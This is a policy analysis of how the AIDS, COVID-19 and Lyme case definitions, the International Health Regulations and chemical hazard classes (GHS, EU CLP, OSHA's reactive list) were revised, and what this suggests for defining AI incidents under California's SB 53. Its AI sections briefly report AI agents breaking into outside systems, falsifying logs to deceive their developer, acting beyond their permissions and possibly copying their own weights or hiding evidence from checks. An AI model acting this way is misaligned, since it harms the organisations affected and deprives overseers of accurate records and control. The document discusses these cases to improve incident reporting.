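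A case definition serves a different purpose from a doctor's diagnosis. A doctor can use anything that helps explain one patient's illness, including later tests, while an epidemiologist needs thousands of people in different cities to sort patients in the same way. The US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) explained this difference when it revised its definition of AIDS (CDC, 1987). The agency wanted consistent statistics, and expected doctors to diagnose serious HIV disease in some patients who did not meet the definition. It accepted a repeatedly positive screening test without a confirmatory one, because a few false positives among people who already had a typical AIDS illness would hardly affect the national figures. It still strongly recommended the confirmatory test for diagnosing individual patients.

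### Who changes a definition in the United States

States collect disease reports under their own laws and send them to CDC. The officials who have to apply a national case definition also vote on it through the Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists (CSTE), an association of health department epidemiologists. A revision now begins with a position statement, in which members explain what is wrong with the current definition and propose new criteria. The council votes on the statement, normally at its annual meeting in June. CDC then publishes the new definition with a start date, usually 1 January, so that the same definition applies to a whole year's figures.

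The time needed to revise a case definition varies widely. In June 1985 the epidemiologists' council passed resolutions on AIDS at its meeting in Madison, Wisconsin, and CDC adopted them immediately. CDC's *Publication of Revised Case Definition for AIDS Surveillance* (1987) announced that the next revision, which the council had already endorsed, would be released on 14 August and take effect on 1 September. Health departments needed the gap to put new software and report forms in place. The revision after that took more than a year, and by then benefits, funding and a lawsuit depended on the wording. CDC proposed it in November 1991, took public comments, held an open meeting in September 1992 and put it into effect on 1 January 1993.

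### AIDS, 1982 to 1987

CDC published its first AIDS definition in September 1982, when it had reports of 593 cases and nobody knew the cause. *Update on Acquired Immune Deficiency Syndrome (AIDS)* defined a case as an illness that pointed to an immune defect in a person with no known reason for one. The qualifying illnesses included Kaposi's sarcoma (a rare cancer), Pneumocystis pneumonia and other listed opportunistic infections, which seldom make people with healthy immune systems seriously ill. Doctors generally had to prove the diagnosis from tissue or a culture. Kaposi's sarcoma counted only in people under 60, because doctors already knew of a milder form in the elderly. According to a CDC history of the epidemic, the definition had to emphasise specificity and accurate diagnosis.

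The 1982 notice listed the errors the definition would produce. It would miss people who had no symptoms, those with only fever and weight loss, and those with diseases such as tuberculosis that were too common among other patients to be a reliable sign. It would also include some patients whose immune systems were fine. CDC used the definition anyway because there was no reliable, cheap and widely available test. It also asked doctors to report patients who belonged to none of the known risk groups, because otherwise the count would have tended to confirm what investigators already believed.

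By 1985 researchers had identified the virus now called HIV and developed an antibody test for it. CDC's *Revision of the Case Definition of Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome for National Reporting* added five illnesses to the definition for patients who tested positive, including Kaposi's sarcoma at 60 or over. It also excluded patients who tested negative, unless another virus test or their immune cell counts suggested otherwise.

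The change reclassified less than 1% of earlier cases. The epidemiologists had chosen to keep the national definition limited to severe illness, and asked CDC to write separate, broader classifications for treatment, prevention and research. CDC also kept cases that met the new definition distinguishable from those that met the old one, so anyone could still follow the trend.

The 1987 revision of the AIDS case definition dealt with two groups of patients that the definition still missed. Some had disabling or fatal conditions that were not on the list, such as dementia or severe wasting caused by HIV. Others had a listed disease, but their doctors had diagnosed it from symptoms without the required laboratory proof. CDC put this second group at 10–15% of patients with the listed diseases and suspected the share was growing. From September 1987, these "presumptive" diagnoses counted for seven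 of the diseases if the patient had laboratory evidence of HIV.

*Evolution of the CDC's Case Definition of AIDS*, an appendix to a 1992 report for Congress, shows how the 1987 revision of the definition affected reported cases. Health departments reported 40,836 cases between September 1987 and December 1988, and 29% of them met only the new definition. Women made up 15% of this group, compared with 9% of the cases that met the older criteria. Heterosexual people who injected drugs made up 35% of the cases that met only the new definition and 18% of those that met the older criteria.

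The main report, *The CDC's Case Definition of AIDS* (1992) by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, gives part of the explanation. Overburdened public hospitals could not always carry out the definitive tests, so a rule meant to exclude doubtful cases had apparently also excluded patients whose hospitals were short of time.

### AIDS in 1993 and the women whom the definition missed

The 1987 list still relied heavily on illnesses that doctors had first seen in men who had sex with men. It omitted several gynaecological conditions that, according to OTA, small studies and case reports had found to be more common in women with HIV than in other women. These included pelvic inflammatory disease, recurrent vaginal yeast infections and cervical dysplasia (abnormal cells that can precede cancer).

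The omission had consequences that CDC had not intended. Since 1983 the Social Security Administration had used CDC's definition to assess claims for disability benefits. People who met it almost always received benefits, while seriously ill people who did not meet it had to prove that they could not work. Federal AIDS money for cities also depended on how many cases met the definition.

In October 1990 the lawyer Terry McGovern sued the federal health department on behalf of women who had been refused benefits. *Litigating Risk*, a legal history of the campaign, describes a meeting the next month between CDC staff and ACT UP activists. CDC argued that the gynaecological illnesses also occurred in women without HIV, so adding them could produce many false positives. The activists replied that CDC had put men's illnesses on the list with far less evidence. CDC also said it had repeatedly asked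 the Social Security Administration to stop using the definition for benefits.

CDC's worry about false positives was weaker than it sounds, because requiring a positive HIV test would have excluded women without the virus. But a woman with HIV could also have pelvic inflammatory disease while her immune system was still fairly strong, so the illness was a poor indicator of the severe stage that CDC was trying to count.

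CDC proposed counting anyone with HIV as an AIDS case if they had fewer than 200 CD4 cells per microlitre of blood. This largely avoided arguments over individual illnesses, because CD4 cells are the immune cells that HIV mainly attacks, and their count measures the damage directly, whichever illness follows. Activists still objected, and at the open meeting on 2 September 1992 a coalition asked for three more conditions. *The consensus statement* lists them as cervical cancer, pulmonary tuberculosis and recurrent bacterial pneumonia. CDC added invasive cervical cancer, pulmonary tuberculosis and recurrent pneumonia, the last whether or not a laboratory had found bacteria. It did not add pelvic inflammatory disease or yeast infections, which activists had demanded in 1990.

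In *1993 Revised Classification System for HIV Infection and Expanded Surveillance Case Definition*, Castro, Ward and colleagues explain why CDC required repeated pneumonia rather than a single episode. They compared people with HIV whose CD4 counts were below 200 with those whose counts were higher. In a 12-month period, about 13% of the first group and 3% of the second had a single episode of pneumonia, while 2.8% and 0.14% had multiple episodes. A single episode was about four times as common in people with severe immune damage, but repeated episodes were about twenty times as common. Requiring a second episode made the criterion far more specific, but it excluded most of the people with severe immune damage who had had pneumonia. Similarly, CDC chose invasive cervical cancer over dysplasia because dysplasia is common, often does not progress and can be hard to diagnose.

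According to CDC's *Impact of the Expanded AIDS Surveillance Case Definition for Adolescents and Adults*, health departments reported 103,500 AIDS cases in 1993, up 111% from 49,016 in 1992. CDC had forecast a rise of about 75%. Of the 1993 cases, 55,432 qualified only under the new criteria. The other 48,068 met the old criteria, 2% fewer than the year before. CDC warned that this decline was not a precise measure of the trend, because doctors who could report a low CD4 count had less reason to record an illness as well. Part of the overall increase came from a backlog of people diagnosed in earlier years. Reports fell from 33,875 in the first quarter of 1993 to 18,957 in the fourth.

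The CD4 count accounted for 91% of the cases that qualified through the new criteria. Tuberculosis added 3,988 cases, recurrent pneumonia 1,251 and invasive cervical cancer 151. Reported cases rose by 151% among women and 105% among men, but women's share of the total rose only from 13% to 16%. The dispute over which illnesses to list had drawn attention to the women whom the definition missed, but most of them qualified through the CD4 threshold.

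The threshold could only identify people who had had a CD4 test. Reported cases rose most among people with haemophilia, by 189%. New infections in that group had been rare since 1985, so CDC thought the rise might reflect how closely their doctors monitored them. The share of cases that qualified through the new criteria ranged from 35% in North Carolina to 71% in Colorado. OTA had warned before the change that poorer women and people who injected drugs might have less access to CD4 tests, which could distort the data on who was ill.

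In December 1991, the Social Security Administration published its own criteria for disability from HIV. They included several illnesses that CDC had left out, but often also required an assessment of how much the illness limited the person's daily life. This separated eligibility for benefits from CDC's case count, so CDC could change its definition in 1993 without changing anyone's entitlement.

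### COVID-19 in China

China's National Health Commission issued seven versions of its COVID-19 guideline in seven weeks. The case definition in the first version was narrow, partly because investigators were still looking for the source of the outbreak and concentrated on patients with a link to Wuhan. It was a flawed measure of spread because it excluded patients infected in other cities who had no link to Wuhan.

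| Version | In force (2020) | Main change | Estimated increase in the share of infections detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15–17 January | First national definition | – |
| 2 | 18–21 January | Patients no longer had to have failed to respond to antibiotics; a PCR test, which detects the virus's genetic material, could replace genome sequencing | 7.1 times |
| 3 | 22–26 January | New severity categories, same case definition | None |
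| 4 | 27 January–3 February | Links to other affected areas counted; two types of clinical sign were enough instead of three | 2.8 times, compared with version 2 |
| 5 | 4–17 February | In Hubei, the province around Wuhan, symptoms and a chest image were enough without a virus test | 4.2 times |
| 6 | 18 February–2 March | The special category for Hubei ended | No estimate |
| 7 | From 3 March | Antibody tests could confirm a case | No estimate |

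Tsang and colleagues estimated the figures in the last column from the shape of the epidemic curve, the number of new cases by the day symptoms began. An uncontrolled epidemic grows roughly exponentially, so its curve is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If a wider definition catches a larger share of infections, the line jumps to a higher level and then continues at the same slope. The researchers fitted a model with a jump at each change of definition. They spread each jump over the ten preceding days, because people who had fallen ill shortly before a change could still qualify under the new version. The model also let the growth rate change on 23 January, when Wuhan went into lockdown.

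Multiplied together, the three increases imply that version 5 detected roughly 80 times as large a share of infections as version 1. If version 5 had applied from the start and enough tests had been available, the model's results suggest that China would have confirmed about 232,000 cases by 20 February (plausible range 161,000 to 359,000), compared with the official count of 55,508.

The changes to the case definition also made the epidemic appear to grow faster than it did. Cases in Wuhan before the lockdown appeared to double every 4.5 days, but the doubling time was 8.7 days after adjusting for the changes. The adjustment also lowered the estimated number of people each patient infected at the start of the outbreak from between 2.8 and 3.5 to between 1.8 and 2.0. A government planning hospital beds from the unadjusted curve would have greatly overestimated the coming demand, even though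 the curve left out most infections.

These estimates are less certain than their decimal places make them look. In the model, each new definition had the same effect throughout China, although the biggest change in version 5 applied only in Hubei. Laboratories were also expanding their testing in the same weeks, and a model of this kind cannot easily separate the effect of a wider definition from that of a larger supply of tests, so the jumps are best read as the combined effect of both. Allowing 15 days of earlier cases instead of ten gave increases of between 3.0 and 8.8 times and a total of 253,000, so the overall result does not depend on that choice.

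Version 5 added the Hubei category because hospitals there had more patients than they could test. It let doctors count and isolate people based on a chest image. The government withdrew the category within about two weeks, once it judged that laboratories could test everyone.

### Lyme disease in 2022

Lyme disease is a bacterial infection spread by ticks. Before 2022, health departments in the United States needed clinical information to classify a case, which usually meant contacting the doctor after a positive blood test. The worst affected states had too many positive tests to follow up. *Surveillance for Lyme Disease After Implementation of a Revised Case Definition* explains that several states, including New York and Massachusetts, had adopted their own methods, which kept many cases from reaching CDC and made it impossible to compare one state with another.

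From 1 January 2022, CSTE and CDC set different Lyme disease reporting rules for high-incidence states and other states. The rules were loosened for high-incidence states, those with at least 10 confirmed cases per 100,000 people for three years, which could now report a case on laboratory evidence alone. Other states still needed clinical information, and their rules were tightened to require objective signs of infection for a probable case. This makes statistical sense, because a positive test is more likely to be a false alarm where Lyme disease is rare.

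States reported 62,551 cases of Lyme disease in 2022, 68.5% above the yearly average of 37,118 for 2017–2019. Kugeler and colleagues left out 2020 and 2021 because the pandemic had disrupted reporting. Cases rose by 72.9% in the high-incidence states and by 10.0% in the others. In Massachusetts they rose from 144 a year to 5,052, while in Pennsylvania they fell from 10,369 to 8,413. Kugeler and colleagues attribute the national rise to the new method rather than a greater risk of infection. The jump in Massachusetts supports this explanation, because the risk of infection there is very unlikely to have increased 35-fold.

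The new definition also has drawbacks. Antibodies can stay in the blood for months or years, so some positive tests reflect an old infection. This may be one reason the count more than doubled among people aged 65 and over. In the first weeks of an infection, a patient may have the typical rash but no detectable antibodies, so a system that relies on laboratories will tend to miss that person.

Health departments also lost information about when patients fell ill, which they knew in 67.8% of cases in 2017–2019 but only 4.8% in 2022. For most of the country's Lyme cases, nobody now collects the facts needed to apply the old definition, so a detailed comparison with earlier years is impossible. After the 1993 AIDS revision, by contrast, CDC's *Trends in AIDS Diagnosis and Reporting Under the Expanded Surveillance Definition* could still estimate the trend under the old definition, a rise of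 about 3%.

The larger count is still far from complete. CDC's *Lyme Disease Surveillance and Data* puts current reports at more than 80,000 a year, while an estimate from insurance claims suggests doctors treat about 476,000 people for the disease each year.

### How the International Health Regulations catch unknown diseases

All three revisions concerned a disease that already had a name. The International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds almost every country, also have to cover diseases that nobody has seen before. The version in force until 2007 required governments to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) only of cholera, plague and yellow fever. That list did not include SARS, a new and often fatal respiratory disease that began to spread in late 2002.

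The revised regulations, which countries agreed in 2005, replaced the list with a decision instrument. Governments must always notify WHO of a case of any of four diseases: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. For every other event that might be of international concern, including one with an unknown cause, officials answer four questions:

1. Is the public health impact serious?
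2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. The government must always apply the questions to a further list of diseases, including cholera, yellow fever and Ebola, but it does not automatically have to notify WHO about them.

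Suppose a dozen people in a city with a large airport develop a pneumonia that matches no known infection, and two of their nurses then fall ill. The event is unexpected, and the nurses' illness suggests that the disease can spread from person to person. That is enough for a notification, even if nobody has died and no laboratory has found the cause.

Answering the questions requires judgement, so two governments could disagree about what is "serious" or "significant". A government has a reason to answer no, because a notification may lead to the restrictions covered by the fourth question. The regulations partly compensate for this by letting WHO consider reports from other sources and ask the government to verify them.

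### What carries over to AI incidents

Evidence tiers would help with AI incidents because the facts often emerge slowly. The public learned of the Hugging Face intrusion in July but didn't learn of the falsified logs until late August. A definition with a "suspected" tier could have covered the July facts before anyone had determined whether the agents had deceived their developer.

An open category like the four questions would address a different weakness, which is that California's definition is a closed list and none of the 2026 breakouts clearly met it. A rule that also covered serious and unexpected events could have applied to several of them without naming the behaviour in advance. It would be harder to enforce than a list, since a company could honestly disagree with the state about what was unexpected. This difficulty matters more under a law with fines than under a treaty that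 relies mainly on cooperation.

Dating each version of the definition is the easiest of these practices to apply to AI incidents. If every record shows which version an event met, as CDC arranged in 1985, a revision need not make the older records useless. The record also has to keep the facts on which the old definition depended, as the Lyme figures show.

Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Unlike a virus, a company can change its behaviour in response to a new definition. If a definition exempts behaviour in certain evaluations, for example, a developer has a reason to describe its tests as evaluations of that kind. Models may also react to what they expect someone to check, as the agents in July did when they altered their logs. A model that has learned about reporting rules in training could conceivably hide the evidence those rules require.

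The people who report diseases have incentives too, but these have sometimes favoured reporting. Under the federal AIDS programmes, a city that found more cases could receive more money. An AI developer that reports more incidents can expect questions from regulators and bad press, so its incentives are more like those of a government deciding whether to notify WHO.

AI also lacks an equivalent of the HIV antibody test, which let CDC add illnesses and remove false positives in the same revision because CDC could check each patient for the cause. No test can show that a model has deceived its developer or that people have lost control of it. Investigators have to infer this from logs, the model's written reasoning and attempts to reproduce the behaviour, and a model may act differently when someone is testing it. AI incident definitions are therefore roughly like the 1982 AIDS definition,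 which relied on outward signs because nobody could yet test for the cause.

Finally, evidence about a disease is spread among patients, doctors, hospitals and laboratories. Under the Lyme rules, a health department can count a case from a laboratory report without hearing from the doctor. Most of the evidence about an AI incident is in the developer's logs, which outsiders such as METR can see only under conditions the developer sets. When an agent breaks into another organisation's systems, the victim also has evidence, as Hugging Face did in July. If an agent misbehaves only on its developer's network, outsiders may be unable to report it.

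## How chemical hazard categories are revised

A disease case definition applies to people who may already be ill, but chemical regulators more often classify a substance by the harm it could do, whether or not it has hurt anyone. The main international standard for this is the Globally Harmonized System (GHS), a set of criteria and warning labels that the United Nations maintains and countries write into their own laws.

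### Hazard classes and cut-offs

Before the United Nations' *Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)*, one country might treat a chemical as flammable or cancer-causing while another did not, so exporters had to prepare different labels for different markets. A UN conference called for a common system in 1992, and the first edition came out in 2003. The tenth edition (2023) has 17 chapters on physical hazards such as explosives, ten on health hazards and two on environmental hazards. A hazard *class* is a kind of danger, such as acute toxicity. A *category* is a degree of danger within a class, and Category 1 is the worst.

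The GHS classifies hazard and leaves most decisions about risk to national authorities. Hazard is a substance's capacity to do harm, while risk is the likelihood of harm once people are exposed to it:

hazard × exposure = risk

A poison is equally hazardous in a sealed drum and in an open bowl, but the open bowl is riskier because people are more likely to be exposed to it. A hazardous substance can therefore have a clean safety record if exposure is low. According to the chapter on eye damage, a lack of incidents in accident or poison-centre databases is not evidence that a substance needs no classification, because exposures are generally unknown or uncertain.

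Acute toxicity is an example of how a test result becomes a category. It is the danger of death or serious illness after a single or short exposure, and is usually measured by the dose or concentration that kills half the test animals.

| Category | Lethal dose if swallowed (mg per kg of body weight) | Lethal vapour concentration over four hours (mg per litre) | Label for swallowing |
|---|---|---|---|
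| 1 | Up to 5 | Up to 0.5 | Danger: fatal |
| 2 | Over 5, up to 50 | Over 0.5, up to 2 | Danger: fatal |
| 3 | Over 50, up to 300 | Over 2, up to 10 | Danger: toxic |
| 4 | Over 300, up to 2,000 | Over 10, up to 20 | Warning: harmful |
| 5 | Over 2,000, up to 5,000 | Equivalent doses | Warning: may be harmful |

In one of the UN's worked examples, a laboratory finds that 13.6 mg/l of a vapour kills half the animals in six hours. The cut-offs assume four hours, so the laboratory has to convert the result:

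four-hour value = (Cⁿ × t / 4)^(1/n)

Here *C* is the measured concentration, *t* is the test's length in hours, and *n* is a constant for the chemical, set at 2 if its value is unknown. The converted concentration is √(13.6² × 6 / 4), or 16.7 mg/l, which is in Category 4. A six-hour result of 17 mg/l would convert to 20.8 mg/l and miss Category 4, even though 17 is below the cut-off of 20. A numerical cut-off therefore means little unless the test conditions are also fixed.

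The GHS also has a formula for mixtures, so that companies don't have to test every product on animals:

100 / ATE of the mixture = sum of (*C* / ATE) over the ingredients

ATE is the acute toxicity estimate, usually the lethal dose from the test, and *C* is now the ingredient's percentage of the mixture. Suppose a product is 10% of a substance with an oral ATE of 100 mg/kg, and the rest is water, which the formula ignores. The sum is 10/100, or 0.1, so the mixture's ATE is 1,000 mg/kg. This puts the product in Category 4, although the pure substance is in Category 3.

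The cut-offs are partly a compromise. The negotiators chose five categories to accommodate countries' existing systems, and took the Category 1 limits mainly from the rules for transporting dangerous goods. The 300 mg/kg cut-off is useful because everyone applies the same number, not because a chemical's effect on rats changes abruptly at that dose.

### Building blocks and the two-year cycle

Under the GHS's "building block" rule, each authority chooses which hazard classes to apply and how many categories to use within a class. Transport regulators, for example, have left out long-term health effects because of the kinds of exposure they expect.

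The rule also bars authorities from altering the cut-offs of a category they adopt, and requires them to adopt all the more severe categories in that class. For acute toxicity, a country can stop at Category 3, but it can't move the boundary between Categories 3 and 4. Two countries that cover different ranges should therefore still agree on a substance that both classify from the same data.

A UN sub-committee of experts maintains the hazard criteria and decides when they need updating. Its parent committee adopts the amendments every second December, and the UN publishes a new edition the following year. The sub-committee has to keep the system up to date but stable enough for countries to adopt, and these aims can conflict.

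### How a new class enters the GHS

Desensitised explosives are explosives to which a manufacturer has added another substance to suppress their explosive properties. They became a separate class in the sixth edition in 2015, according to the reference site GHS Pictograms. In the 2023 edition, their category depends mainly on how fast they burn, after a standard correction:

- Category 1: from 300 to 1,200 kg per minute
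- Category 2: from 140 to just under 300
- Category 3: from 60 to just under 140
- Category 4: below 60

A material that burns faster than 1,200 kg per minute, or explodes all at once in the test, goes back into the ordinary class for explosives. One that would release less than 300 joules per gram as it decomposes is also outside the new class, but may belong in another, such as flammable solids. The drafters specified where excluded materials go, which helps prevent gaps and double counting.

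The UN committee amended the classification procedure for these explosives in December 2022, and the United Nations (2025) lists further amendments in its report on the next round. The class needed at least two corrections in its first ten years, although it had numerical thresholds and laboratory tests.

For the eleventh edition of its chemical classification system, the UN widened an existing class instead of creating a new one. "Hazardous to the ozone layer" became "hazardous to the atmospheric system", with a new category for substances that contribute to global warming, according to slides from the United Nations (2025). The compliance consultancy CIRS Group reports that Austria, the EU, Finland, Germany and the UK had proposed the change. Under the proposal, damage to the ozone layer kept its own category, so the broader title did not require changes to older classifications.

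The proposal identified the warming substances as those listed in the annexes to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting gases. A system based on criteria can therefore still use a list when another body maintains a suitable one. CIRS Group's *Breaking! The 11th Revised Edition of the UN GHS Officially Released* (2025) reports that the new edition appeared online on 12 September 2025.

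### The EU's new classes of 2023

The EU applies the GHS through its Classification, Labelling and Packaging (CLP) Regulation. In 2023 the EU added four hazard classes that the GHS did not have. Two cover endocrine disruptors, substances that cause harm by interfering with hormones, with one class for human health and one for the environment. The other two cover substances that persist in the environment and either build up in living things or spread through water.

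The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/707* (2023) requires evidence of three things before a substance counts as an endocrine disruptor:

1. It acts on the hormone system.
2. It has an adverse effect on an intact organism, its offspring or later generations.
3. There is a biologically plausible link between the two.

Category 1 is for "known or presumed" endocrine disruptors and Category 2 for "suspected" ones. A suspected disruptor must still meet all three criteria, but the evidence is not convincing enough for Category 1. The link between endocrine activity and the adverse effect has to fit existing biological knowledge but need not be proven for the particular substance. Effects that are only a by-product of general poisoning do not count, and a substance is excluded from the human health class if the evidence conclusively shows that its effects are not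 relevant to people.

The criteria for persistent substances are mostly numerical:

| Property | Measure | Threshold | "Very" threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | Half-life in fresh water | Over 40 days | Over 60 days |
| Persistent | Half-life in soil | Over 120 days | Over 180 days |
| Bioaccumulative | Concentration in aquatic species compared with the water | Over 2,000 times | Over 5,000 times |
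| Mobile | log K<sub>oc</sub>, which measures how strongly the organic matter in soil holds the substance | Below 3 | Below 2 |

A substance that meets only the ordinary thresholds for persistence and bioaccumulation must also be toxic to qualify. A very persistent and very bioaccumulative substance qualifies even if nobody has shown that it harms anything. The Commission's reason is that such a substance accumulates, its long-term effects are hard to predict, and exposure is difficult to reverse once it is in the environment.

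The Commission decided against a "suspected" category for persistent and bioaccumulative substances. The existing criteria required strong evidence, and the Commission argued that a weaker tier based on screening tests would include too many substances and overlap with other environmental classes. Adding a tier for weaker evidence therefore has a drawback that grows with the number of false alarms the evidence produces.

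Regulators had several years' experience with criteria for endocrine disruptors in two narrower fields before the criteria covered chemicals in general. The World Health Organization defined endocrine disruptors in 2002, and the EU added criteria for them to its rules on biocides in 2017 and pesticides in 2018. A draft of the regulation from the European Commission lists meetings of its endocrine disruptor experts from February 2020 to February 2022, with industry and other stakeholders present.

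Suppliers then had time to adapt:

| Product | New to the market | Already on the market |
|---|---|---|
| Substances | 1 May 2025 | 1 November 2026 |
| Mixtures | 1 May 2026 | 1 May 2028 |

The new rules apply to mixtures later, presumably because a company that blends ingredients needs to know how its suppliers have classified them. Companies could apply the rules early. During the transition, a missing warning may mean either that the supplier assessed the product and found no such hazard, or that it did not have to assess the product yet.

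When the EU added endocrine classes on its own, it weakened the harmonisation that the GHS was meant to achieve. *Regulatory provisions*, from Germany's statutory accident insurance association (DGUV), notes that these classes are not yet in the GHS and apply only under the CLP Regulation. An exporter may therefore need one label for the EU and another elsewhere. If the UN later adopts different criteria, companies may have to classify the same substances again.

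The EU can reasonably reply that the building-block rule requires consistency only for hazards that the GHS already covers, so a new class does not change any shared cut-off. The Commission gave the new warnings codes that begin with "EUH", which mark them as specific to the EU, and left any new pictograms for the UN to agree. This avoids confusion between the two systems but not the extra cost. The alternative was to wait for the UN, whose summary of the main changes in the 2025 edition does not include any of the four classes.

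### The failure of a fixed list

In 1992, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued a safety standard for workplaces that handle highly hazardous chemicals. For reactive chemicals, which can explode, catch fire or give off toxic gas when a reaction gets out of control, the standard relied on a list of named substances.

OSHA chose 38 chemicals for their reactivity from a 1975 National Fire Protection Association publication that rated chemicals from 0 to 4 for instability. The association had designed the ratings to help firefighters in emergencies. The ratings covered how unstable a substance was by itself or with water, but not with other chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) listed 130 chemicals for a similar rule but included none for reactivity, because it could not find a sound technical criterion.

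The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, tested these lists against past events. For its report *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002), staff searched more than 40 sources for serious incidents between January 1980 and June 2001. They counted sudden events in which an uncontrolled reaction killed or injured people, caused significant property damage or contamination, or forced people nearby to evacuate or take shelter. They also surveyed companies, visited plants and held a public hearing.

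The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's 2002 study of reactive chemical hazards found 167 incidents, 48 of them fatal, with 108 deaths in total. More than half of the incidents involved chemicals that the federal process-safety rules did not cover.

| Rule | Chemicals covered | Chemicals not covered | Could not be determined |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| EPA | 20% | 60% | 20% |

If all 167 incidents should have been covered by the rules, OSHA's list had a sensitivity of 30% to 50% and EPA's had 20% to 40%, depending on how the undetermined cases are counted. These figures are rough. The Board warned that its data were only a sample and could not show trends. It also included incidents from before the rules existed, and checked whether the chemical was covered, not whether the plant held enough of it for the rule to apply.

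A longer list would not have solved the problem. The Board calculated that adding every chemical with an instability rating of 1 or higher would still have covered fewer than half the incidents, because nearly 60% involved chemicals that were rated 0 or had no rating. Only about 10% involved chemicals with the two highest ratings.

In 1995, workers at Napp Technologies in New Jersey were blending aluminium powder, rated 1, with sodium hydrosulfite, rated 2, when water got into the blender, probably through a mechanical failure. The explosion and fire killed five employees. Neither ingredient was on OSHA's list, but the company that had ordered the blend rated the finished product 3 on its safety data sheet.

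The Board concluded that reactivity is "not necessarily an intrinsic property" of a substance, because it also depends on temperature, pressure, quantity, concentration, impurities and the other chemicals present. Published literature already described the hazards in more than 90% of the incidents, so a lack of chemical knowledge was seldom the problem. The Board recommended that OSHA and EPA cover dangerous chemical combinations and process conditions, and that OSHA use objective criteria such as the heat a reaction releases.

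### What regulators did after the study

The New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection (2003) added two groups of reactive substances to its accident-prevention programme from 4 August 2003. According to PFFC's *EPA Considering NJ Model for Regulating Reactive Chemicals*, the first is a list of inherently reactive substances, and the second covers mixtures that companies make on purpose. Under the New Jersey code, a mixture qualifies if it involves certain chemical structures and its reaction releases at least 100 calories per gram. A mixture that nobody has made before can meet this test without first being added to a list.

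Industry officials objected that the calculations would be a heavy burden, especially for small firms. Trade associations had made a similar argument in 1996 against expanding OSHA's standard, saying the expansion would greatly increase costs without substantial benefits. The objection has some merit, because a company can check a list in minutes but may need a chemist to apply a criterion.

OSHA left its list unchanged. The agency's head, John Henshaw, said it would offer guidance and rely on its general duty clause (EHS Today, *Reactive Chemical Hazards*). That clause requires employers to protect workers from recognised hazards even when no specific standard applies. To use it, OSHA must show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard, but the Board had found no industry standard on managing reactive hazards that could serve as proof. In February 2004 the Board voted unanimously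 to call OSHA's refusal "unacceptable" (EHS Today, *Safety Board Calls OSHA's Inaction on Reactives "Unacceptable"*, 2004).

OSHA eventually started collecting data on reactive incidents, and slides from the Chemical Safety Board list that recommendation as closed with acceptable action. The standard did not change. In December 2020, a dryer exploded at the Optima Belle plant in West Virginia while workers were removing water from a chlorine compound. The explosion killed one employee and caused an estimated $33.1 million in damage.

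Neither federal list included the compound, according to a summary by the consultancy Primatech. In July 2023, the Chemical Safety Board again asked OSHA to cover reactive hazards, in almost the same words as its first request more than 20 years earlier (*Recommendation Status Change Summary*, 2023).

### What carries over to AI incidents

The clearest lesson is to define incidents by criteria rather than lists. Adding "breaks into another company's servers" to the list in California's SB 53 would cover most of the 2026 breakouts but not the agent that submitted visa applications to a real government website. A criterion such as "acts outside the permissions it was given" could cover both kinds of incident, though someone would have to decide what the permissions were.

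Chemical rules can also apply before anyone is hurt. The EU classifies very persistent, very bioaccumulative substances without proof of toxicity because the damage would be hard to undo. The same reasoning could apply to a model that copies its own weights to an outside server, since its developer might be unable to delete every copy. But an incident definition describes an event rather than a substance, so an AI version of the rule would have to specify what the model did as well as what it can do.

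The building-block rule would make incident counts easier to compare between jurisdictions. The OECD's definition and the EU's stricter one produce different counts. If the OECD had graded each harm by severity, with fixed boundaries, the EU could have adopted only the upper grades. Its counts would then be comparable with other jurisdictions' counts for the same grades.

Transition periods would also be useful when AI incident definitions are revised, but they would need to be shorter than those for chemicals. The last deadline for the EU's new hazard classes comes more than five years after publication. Chemicals can sit on shelves for years without changing, but an AI developer might replace its main model several times in that period.

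The comparison is weakest on measurement. A substance's lethal dose stays roughly the same across laboratories that follow the same method. The GHS lets a manufacturer apply one batch's test result to later batches unless it has reason to expect a significant difference. An AI model's behaviour depends on its tools, permissions, instructions and safeguards. Developers change these often, so a test result for the model alone may not apply to the product a month later.

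Reactive chemicals are therefore a better parallel than poisons. In the Anthropic cases, Claude models reached real organisations after an outside evaluator left an internet connection open, much as water reached the powders at Napp. Criteria for AI would have to cover the combination of model, tools and access, as New Jersey's rule covers the mixture. New Jersey could base its rule on heat of reaction, which chemists can calculate or measure with standard methods, but there is no equally settled measure of how likely an agent is to exceed its permissions.

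## When to revise an incident definition and who can do it

The gaps in CDC's AIDS definition and OSHA's chemical list became clear when cases arose that they did not cover. An agency, company or database operator that defines AI incidents likewise needs a routine for collecting events that do not fit its definition, and needs to know in advance who can change the wording.

### Signs that a definition is failing

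Staff can start by keeping a file of rejected reports. When they reject a report, or tell somebody who asks that an event need not be reported, they record the facts, the date, the version of the definition and the clause that the event failed. A few rejections mean little, but if events that staff consider serious keep failing the same clause, the clause is probably flawed.

California's reporting form makes it hard to build a file of doubtful cases. SB 53 requires developers to explain on the form why an incident qualifies as a critical safety incident, so they have little reason to report one that might not. The act lists what the form must include but does not rule out additions, so Cal OES could probably add an option for serious events that do not clearly qualify. However, the act's exemption from public records requests covers reports of critical safety incidents, and may not protect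 a report of an event that turns out not to be one.

A growing "other" category is easier to spot, if the scheme has one. Editors can track its share of incidents each quarter and read a sample of its entries, because a rise may only mean that staff are sorting in a hurry. SB 53's definition has four categories and no "other", so California cannot use this sign.

Serious events that victims or journalists reveal first are a third kind of evidence. GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, breached firms and government evaluators, and infers that reporting regimes have important gaps. The inference is fair for California, where an official testified that the best-known case fell below the threshold, but weaker for the EU, where OpenAI did notify the authorities. Regulators often keep incident reports confidential, so the public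 may hear about an event from a victim when the regulator already has a report. Agencies could settle the question by recording who first told them about each serious event.

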